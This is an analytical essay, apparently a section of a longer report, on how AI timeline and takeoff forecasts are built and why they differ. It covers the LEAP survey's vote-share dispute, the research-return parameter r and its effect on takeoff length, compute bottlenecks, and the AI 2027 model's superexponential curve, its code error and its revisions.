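Even a carefully specified target can be reported inconsistently. The main text of the institute's 2026 post compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a harder standard. The panelists probably saw the main text's version, which gives the criteria in full, but a reader who relied on the footnote would think the 2050 date referred to a different event.

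### When a vote share became a probability

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute over what its answers meant. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

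The 2025 forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that the panelists had instead predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. The post raised two separate problems with the reported figure.

One problem is the phrase "best match". If AI outcompetes every software engineer by 2030 but still writes dull novels, the rapid scenario might be the best match of the three even though it hasn't come true. The institute quickly accepted this point.

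The other problem is that panelists forecast a share of votes, which is not a probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer, "30%", as one who is 99% sure. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal took up this objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and discussed it with the institute.

A little algebra shows how much the difference matters. Let p be a panelist's probability that AI progress will really be rapid, r the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that case, and n the share that would choose it otherwise. The share she should expect on average is

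p × r + (1 − p) × n.

Many combinations give 23%:

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Any share | 23% | 0% |

The expected share equals the probability if every panelist recognises rapid progress when it happens and none sees it when it doesn't, as in the top row. The two are also equal if the expected errors in each direction cancel out, but they may not. Both cases assume that panelists reported an average. A panelist who thought rapid progress was 23% likely and expected a unanimous vote either way would have answered 0% if she gave the most likely result instead.

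The institute asked about panelists' votes because nobody can measure objectively which scenario best matches the world, but it can count votes and reward accurate predictions of them. It kept the data and corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The later AGI question doesn't have this problem, because it asks for the probability of a defined event, namely that a majority will agree.

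### Forecasters who answer the same question

Standardising the questions would remove some of the spread, but much of it would remain. In Adamczewski's raw data, the researchers who answered the HLMI question by naming years all saw the same wording and format. Their answers for an even chance still ranged from 7 years (2030) at the 15th percentile to 50 years (2073) at the 85th. That 43-year range is more than twice the 17-year effect of the format.

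Some of these people may have understood the same words differently, and they didn't all have the same information. Comparing forecasters within a small group that works closely together reduces both problems. Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to the team that defined the automated coder, and in August 2026 they used the same model of AI progress. Their medians still differed by more than two years and their 90th percentiles by 40 years, differences that a clearer definition would not have removed.

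Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement over AGI to differences of definition, but they find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still reach very different conclusions.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, with Erdil, who had argued publicly that AGI was decades away. Erdil's published median of 2045 is for the full automation of remote work, so a shared definition might bring the two somewhat closer. But Epoch AI traces much of the difference to disagreement over how much improvements in benchmark scores will carry over into wider effects on the world, so the two could agree on a definition and on next year's scores and still expect AGI many years apart.

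## How far takeoff forecasts differ, and why

Forecasters disagree about takeoff at least as much as about timelines. Central estimates of the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, range from 18 months to five years. Most of the dispute is about whether AI that does AI research can keep speeding that research up. The answer depends on how much progress extra research produces, and two plausible values for that quantity give takeoffs of about one year and about 18 years.

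### Four measures of takeoff speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level general intelligence to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years, so even this slow takeoff would be unprecedented.

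In Davidson's 2023 model, takeoff begins when AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it can perform all of them.

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff as the time from the automated coder to superintelligence. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) roughly defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

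These measures can give very different results for the same future. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2026, takes over coding in 2030, reaches human level at everything in 2031 and becomes superintelligent in 2032. Takeoff then lasts five years on Davidson's measure, two on the AI Futures Project's and one on Bostrom's. If world output doubles over the four years from 2033 to 2037, and first doubles within a single year in 2038, Christiano would call this takeoff slow.

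### Published estimates

Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that takeoff would last about three years. That forecast is now out of date because compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. His model's median date for AGI was originally 2040, but the AI Futures Project found that newer data moved it to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden studied a narrower case at Forethought, a research organisation. Their paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts at the point where AI has taken over all research on AI software. They estimated how many years of progress, at recent rates, better software alone could then deliver in under a year.

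Sceptics rarely publish a takeoff length, since many of them doubt that a rapid takeoff will happen, but some have put a probability on acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 METR pilot study on the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). The participants considered it possible but unlikely that the growth rate would triple by 2029.

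| Forecaster | Published | What the forecast measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | Time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all | Best guess about 3 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | Progress packed into less than a year once AI does all software research | About 60% chance of more than 3 years' worth, about 20% chance of more than 10 years' worth |
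| Experts in METR's pilot | August 2025 | Growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | August 2025 | Growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | 8% |
| Metaculus crowd | October 2025 | Time from weakly general AI to superintelligence | Median 33 months, 9 to 135 months (50% interval) |
| AI Futures model with Lifland's inputs | December 2025 | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Median 5 years, 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
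| Lifland's own view | December 2025 | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Median 2 years, 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
| Kokotajlo's own view | December 2025 | Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Median 1.5 years |

Davidson and Houlden seem far more confident than METR's participants, partly because their forecast is conditional on AI already doing all the software research. METR's participants also had to allow for AI not reaching that point by 2029.

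Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model produces from his own inputs. The model leaves out both the automation of the wider economy and AI that designs and builds better hardware. He also thinks that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo also adjusts his forecast towards a faster takeoff, though he trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines.

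In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training of each new model, because a better algorithm is of little use until a company has trained a model with it. This slowed takeoff somewhat and made the fastest cases less likely. Halstead then adjusted the results by hand for what he thought the forecasting model still lacked. To account for faster hardware production, he gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case some research steps can't go any faster.

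By November the team's forecasts had shifted towards faster takeoffs. The superhuman AI researcher did not yet exist, but every author gave at least a 35% chance that both it and a later milestone, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028, which would leave little time between the two.

Some forecasters expect large changes without such a burst. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the AI Futures model's 33 inputs with eight, chosen to be conservative. In most of METR's simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without the superhuman research judgement that drives the fastest AI Futures scenarios.

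### How a small disagreement becomes a large one

Software efficiency is the amount of capability that developers get from a given amount of compute. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually makes software four times as efficient, while if r is 0.5, it makes software only 41% more efficient.

If doubling the effort at a given moment doubles the pace of progress, the growth rate of S is proportional to

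E / S^(1/r).

The denominator reflects the fact that ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S makes the next one 2^(1/r) times as much work.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling takes

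2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. If T is the length of the first doubling and q is this ratio, ten doublings take T × (1 − q^10)/(1 − q), except when q is exactly 1 and they take 10T. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The table assumes that the first takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
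|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.8 years | 18 years |

Early progress would do little to settle the dispute. The first two doublings would take seven months if r is 2 and nine months if it is 0.7. Noisy measurements of software efficiency would make these cases hard to tell apart, even though a thousandfold improvement would then be six months away in the first case and 17 years away in the second.

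The assumption that twice the effort doubles the pace exaggerates the difference, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. If doubling the effort at a given moment multiplies the pace by only 2^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and r is defined as before, the ratio becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). When λ is 0.5, ten doublings take 21 months at r = 2 and seven years at r = 0.7. The dividing line stays at r = 1, but progress accelerates less above it and slows less below it.

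The calculation also leaves out several forces that would change the totals:

- Companies keep buying chips, which would shorten the slow takeoffs.
- Training takes time, so a doubling can't really happen in five days.
- Software efficiency must have a ceiling, which could end a fast takeoff early. Davidson estimated that ceiling by asking people how much further efficiency could improve, and he calls the answer especially speculative.
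- The value of r could fall as researchers use up the best ideas.
- Nobody knows how many doublings separate an automated coder from superintelligence, so the choice of ten is arbitrary.

### Evidence on the return to research

Davidson and Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That range doesn't show whether progress would speed up or slow down, because it includes values that would produce either outcome.

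Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. This ratio equals r when progress is steady. They use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, and they assume that effort also triples, because staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. This gives an r of about 1, almost exactly on the dividing line.

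But AI doesn't yet do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace the assumption that E grows in step with S by two quantities that someone could measure. They express capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale on which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labour or compute, if

r × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

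The last quantity is about 6.5, which they infer from how ECI scores rise with training compute. With r at 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

They estimate the actual gain by comparing two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The left side of the condition is then about 0.6, so the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

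This result depends on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and their formula gives a different threshold for each. The table uses their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
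| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, 9% would be slightly more than enough. But 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain gives about 4% per point, which is below every threshold in the table. Total research effort also rises by a smaller factor than engineers' speed, because research needs compute as well as labour.

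Other evidence suggests stronger feedback. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They cite Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

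In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, is compatible with the September calculation. AI can double the pace of research once without each improvement producing a larger one after it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this distinction with a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. When it is above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees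 an acceleration. Measuring the speed of progress therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of takeoff is under way.

### Compute and other bottlenecks

Many sceptics accept that AI will supply huge amounts of research labour but expect that a shortage of compute for experiments will hold back progress. Let L be research labour and X the compute available for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If the pace of research is √(L × X), a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast. If the pace is 2/(1/L + 1/X), the same increase doesn't quite double it. The first gain is larger because that formula allows labour to partly replace experiments, which the second largely prevents.

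Existing data don't show which formula is more accurate. In 2025 Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour replaces compute, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models also need larger experiments. AI companies could learn more by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. They could more cheaply ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute.

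Even strong feedback could end quickly if AI improves only some parts of the research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, overall efficiency only doubles, which is one of the ten doublings in the earlier calculation. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check.

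Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to apple-picking robots and ask how much of the harvest they can bring in if they reach only the low-hanging fruit. METR has tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times as fast over 82 steps, and METR's very uncertain estimate is that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of labour. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions. The agents in METR's test started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so the result may be weak evidence about areas where easy gains remain.

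Takeoff could also be narrow. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, because a computer can check the result, but improve slowly at work that is harder to judge. Forecasters who measure research speed would then see a fast takeoff, while those who use Christiano's economic measure would see none. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but say it might spread, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

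The AI Futures Project focuses instead on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can speed up research even when compute is scarce. The project asks whether taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With Lifland's median inputs, it does not. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which would correspond to an r of about 0.8 in the formula above. But successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, so the analysis leaves open whether research would speed itself up. Many of its inputs are also intuitive guesses.

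### Forecasts with two humps

A forecaster who is unsure whether r is above or below 1 is considering two kinds of future, and a single middle value may describe neither. If she gives a 55% chance to r = 2 and a 45% chance to r = 0.7, ten doublings take either 13 months or 18 years. Her median is 13 months, and her mean is almost nine years, a length she considers impossible. If she moves ten percentage points from the fast case to the slow one, her median jumps to 18 years. Her 80% interval runs from 13 months to 18 years before and after the change, although she rules out every value between those endpoints.

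Real forecasts are smoother than this, but they have a similar problem. Suppose r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, as in Davidson and Houlden's work, and equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely. In the simple model, about half of the probability then falls on takeoffs of 10 to 25 months, a quarter on takeoffs longer than 18 years, and the remaining quarter on takeoffs between 25 months and 18 years.

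The AI Futures Project's earlier takeoff model, published with *AI 2027*, held the supply of compute fixed, so research either sped itself up or stalled, and takeoff tended to be very fast or very slow. The December 2025 model lets compute grow, so takeoff can continue even when software feedback is weak, and both extremes are less likely. With Lifland's inputs, the median takeoff is five years, but this is a poor guide for officials because a takeoff of about that length is one of the less likely outcomes. The model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder, 17% in the next two years and only about 7% in the two years after that. The remaining half of the probability lies beyond five years.

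A forecaster can avoid this by giving the probability that research speeds itself up, with one distribution of takeoff lengths if it does and another if it doesn't. New evidence about r would mainly change that probability, and readers could see why the median had moved.

### Timelines and takeoff in the same model

In the AI Futures model, simulations with an early arrival also tend to have a fast takeoff. With Lifland's inputs, 17% of all simulations have feedback at least as strong as in the median case of the *AI 2027* model. The share is 35% among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A superhuman coder is a slightly higher bar than an automated coder.

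Two features of the model produce this link. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding, so they shorten both periods. The modellers also assumed that when AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too.

The link matters to anyone who combines the two forecasts. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a superhuman coder in 2027 and takes the 17% chance of strong feedback from the model. Multiplying them gives 3.4% for both, but this treats them as independent. With the 35% that applies to early arrivals, the answer is 7%, about twice as high. The link also widens the forecast for superintelligence itself. If A is the wait for the automated coder and D the length of takeoff, then

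Var(A + D) = Var(A) + Var(D) + 2 Cov(A, D),

and the last term is positive when early arrivals go with fast takeoffs.

Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right that a later automated coder goes with a slower takeoff. If the automated coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more compute, and the first methods that work may use it wastefully. Improving those methods could then produce extremely fast progress. On this view, late arrivals would go with fast takeoffs, so planners could not treat a long wait as a sign of gradual change.

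A forecaster can expect one milestone later than a model does and the next one sooner, because the second date also depends on how fast he expects takeoff to be. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's views as of January 2026. His median for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 1.5 years earlier, so the gap between his two medians was about three years shorter than the model's. His coding date alone would wrongly suggest that he found the model too aggressive overall.

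## What the interval of a model-based forecast leaves out

The interval of a model-based forecast leaves out doubt about the model's equations, and those equations greatly affected the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its model's median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, mostly because it had improved the model and less because of new evidence about AI.

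### From inputs to an interval

The simplest model of this type extends METR's time horizon. If current AI has a horizon of h, the target requires a horizon of H, and the horizon doubles every D months, the wait in months is

D × log₂(H/h).

Nobody knows D or H exactly, so the forecaster gives each a distribution. A common choice is the lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the 80% interval for D runs from 2.5 to 9 months, the median of D is the geometric mean of the two endpoints, about 4.7 months.

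A computer then draws a value for each input and calculates the wait. With h at 15 minutes, a draw of four months for D and 2,000 hours for H gives 13 doublings, or 52 months. The next draw might be seven months and 167 hours, which gives 66 months. After 5,000 draws the computer sorts the results. The 500th shortest wait is the 10th percentile, the 2,500th is the median and the 4,500th is the 90th percentile.

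More draws make these percentiles steadier, but every draw goes through the same formula. If growth in the horizon stalls in 2028, or if AI with a very long horizon still can't do the job, none of the 5,000 results describes what happens.

The width of the interval also depends on whether the inputs vary together. If a forecast adds the lengths of two stages of development, each with a standard deviation of six months, the total has a standard deviation of about 8.5 months if the stages are independent and 12 months if they are perfectly correlated.

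A forecaster can include doubt about the equations in the calculation by running several models and giving each a weight. The combined probability of arrival by a given year is then the weighted average of the models' probabilities. This covers only the models the forecaster includes, and the forecaster usually has to choose the weights by judgement.

### The two methods behind *AI 2027*

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

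Lifland and Jurkovic's time-horizon method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The initial doubling time has a median of about 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. They then added time for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted time because they expected AI to speed up AI research.

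The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added the time needed to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's median was 18 months for reaching month-long projects, three months for handling large codebases and six months for working without ready-made tests. He also added 5.5 months for gaps nobody had thought of. That allowance can make the forecast later, but it can't correct a mistake in how the model adds up the gaps or represents the speedup of research.

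| April 2025 forecast of the superhuman coder | Lifland: median (80% interval) | Jurkovic: median (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also supplied inputs for the benchmarks-and-gaps method. Their combined median was 2032, five years later than the one Jurkovic got from the same equations.

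### A curve that reaches infinity

Both methods give substantial weight to superexponential (faster than exponential) growth. Lifland gave it a probability of 45%, the same as for exponential growth, and put the remaining 10% on slower growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In every case, the model separately adds the speed-up from AI doing AI research.

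In June 2025 titotal, a physicist, published a long critique of the model. A central objection concerned this curve, whose doubling times add up as they do in the takeoff calculation. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, the total time can never exceed D/(1 − r), however many doublings the target requires. With D at 4.5 months and r at 0.9, the limit is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

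The next table gives the waits across Lifland's range for the required horizon. It starts at 15 minutes and leaves out the effects of AI research and of the cost and speed requirements.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
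| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

The longest required horizon is 14,400 times the shortest. This range spreads the dates over more than five years if the doubling time is constant, but over only 13 months if each doubling is shorter than the last. A forecaster can therefore enter a very wide range for an input and still get a narrow interval, because the shape of the curve removes nearly all of that spread.

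The starting point has just as little influence on the superexponential curve. If current AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, it would need about 36 extra doublings. These would delay a ten-year horizon by more than 13 years with a constant doubling time, but by only eight months on the superexponential curve.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), Lifland and his colleagues argue that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Under that rule, starting at 7.5 minutes instead of 15 adds an initial five-month doubling and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. Without the adjustment, halving the starting horizon delays reaching a ten-year horizon by less than a month.

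That deals with the nanosecond example but doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter. If each were 5% shorter, the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30 months. The April simulations used 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland made the rate uncertain in May, which moved the medians by only about a month.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project defends the curve with two arguments. One goes like this:

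1. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person.
2. AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon.
3. If developers can build such AI with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

METR's researchers made a similar point when they introduced the measure. The argument is weaker for someone who treats the horizon as a measure of difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, because there will always be harder tasks. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay exponential for years and accelerate only near the end, though the team's best guess is that the change will be gradual and visible earlier.

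The other argument is that progress on one long task should carry over to others, because going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning, checking and correcting, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge.

To see what this implied for the curve, Lifland estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, without knowing which rates his answers would produce. His estimates for the jumps from one to four hours and from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. His estimates for the jumps from one to four weeks and from one to four years implied 70%. If the 93% rate held throughout, the horizon would become infinite after about 14 times the length of the first doubling. At 70%, it would take about three times that length. Lifland doesn't consider these estimates strong evidence,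 but says there is little else to go on.

The team now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more than 45%, so the critique didn't persuade it to drop the assumption.

### The fit to past data

A modeller can test a forecasting model by running it backwards and comparing the result with what happened. Titotal did this and found that the curves fitted past time horizons poorly and that the code contained an error.

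The error was in calculating how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's median inputs were a factor of 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 at the superhuman coder. For the halfway point between them, the code took the geometric mean of the two factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1 back, giving 1.87. The faulty version gave factors below 1 when extended back in time, which would mean that the AI of a few years ago slowed research down.

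Correcting this calculation moved the time-horizon method's median nine months later. It also improved the superexponential curve's fit to past data, though the exponential curve then fitted the earliest models worse. The AI Futures Project admits that luck played a large part in the better fit, since nobody had tested the fit before publication. The published interval could not reveal the error because every simulation contained it.

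How closely a model must match past data is disputed. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a commentary on the exchange, argues that titotal demands a very strict match and in places goes too far. The AI Futures Project points out that the data series has few points and combines three sets of tasks with different properties, so a close fit proves little.

This reply also weakens the model, because sparse and noisy data leave many alternatives open. Titotal drew several curves that fit the past about equally well but reach the required horizon at very different dates, and the team agrees with this part of the critique. Titotal advises people not to base life decisions on such models and to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team answers that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about AI, and that an explicit model is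 a better basis than intuition alone.

### How far the revisions moved the dates

Lifland had already begun to revise the model in May 2025, partly in response to comments from Peter Johnson. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns to research and delayed the time-horizon method's median by 13 months. After further corrections, that median was November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%.

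| Time-horizon method, Lifland's inputs | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| May 2025 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |

The end of the interval moved by about 13 years in a month when very little happened in AI. The April interval contained the new median, so it wasn't absurdly narrow, but anyone who relied on it would have given the 2040s less weight than the forecaster later thought they deserved.

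With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the April model's median. To find out why, the AI Futures Project compared single runs of the old and new models with every input at its median. The old model's superexponential version reached a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model reached one in December 2031.

| Change between the April and December models | Approximate delay |
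|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs | 1 year |

Slower growth than expected in the 80% time horizon accounts for about 0.6 of the five years. The rest comes mainly from changes to the equations and to the team's judgement about inputs. The old equations implied, for instance, that if AI doubled the pace of software research, efficiency would keep improving twice as fast forever, an assumption the forecasters hadn't noticed they were making.

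The revised model's forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon's growth curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth moves the forecast for the automated coder back five years, to 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to be doing recently, even exponential growth gives 2030.

During 2026, new evidence and further modelling moved the team's forecasts earlier again, and by August Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, so the 2025 revisions don't prove that the first dates were too early. Those revisions show that changes to a model can move its dates by years with little news about AI.

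### Widening the interval by hand

The forecasters know that their model omits things, so they adjust its output. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but gave more probability to very early and very late dates, including a 6% chance that AGI still won't exist in 2050.

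These wider intervals are probably the better guide to what the two men believe, but no calculation shows whether 23 extra years is the right allowance for unknown mistakes. Lifland cites his experience with the April model, whose benchmarks-and-gaps version gave December 2028 while his own judgement was 2030. By December he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but this is one forecaster's assessment of one adjustment, made before the forecast event.

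In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues also stopped relying on the time horizon alone. They combined three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, and each author chose how to weight them. One method uses coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. They think the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon. With the methods combined, the forecast reflects some uncertainty about the equations, but all three methods feed into the same wider model of AI research.

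### One trend, three start years

A forecast can depend heavily on the start year of the data it is fitted to, and the interval from a single fit leaves out the uncertainty in that choice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the full series, which begins in 2019. The doubling time is 131 days using only models from 2023 onwards, and 89 days using only those from 2024 onwards.

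Suppose current AI has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the target requires 2,000 hours, or one working year. The horizon must then grow 125-fold, which takes just under seven doublings. The table shows the wait for each start year, first with a constant doubling time and then with a doubling time that shrinks or grows by 10% with each doubling.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Wait, constant doublings | Wait, each doubling 10% shorter | Wait, each doubling 10% longer |
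|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 620 days | 463 days | 839 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 913 days | 681 days | 1,235 days |
| 2019 | 196 days | 1,365 days | 1,019 days | 1,847 days |

Assuming a constant doubling time, changing only the start year of the fit moves the forecast date by about two years. A statistical interval around any one of these fits measures how closely the data points follow the line, assuming that the line is right and will continue. If the fit from 2023 had a standard error of 10%, for example, its 80% interval would run from about 800 to 1,030 days and exclude both of the other estimates. To include them, the interval would have to run from 32% below its central estimate to 50% above.

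Allowing the doublings to get shorter or longer widens the range to between 463 and 1,847 days, or about 15 months to five years. The nine combinations are not equally sensible, because someone who believes that doublings are getting shorter should start from a recent rate, not from the average since 2019.

A forecaster can allow for the choice of start year by widening the range of doubling times used as input. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic compared a long-run doubling time of seven months with one of about three and a half months since 2024, and settled on an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. That interval gives 530 to 1,910 days for the same increase in the horizon. This range contains all three constant-doubling answers, but only because the forecasters did not rely on a single fit.

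The choice of start year is partly a claim about what caused the recent speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December 2025. Yet METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown.

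### Corrections, reliability and the end of the scale

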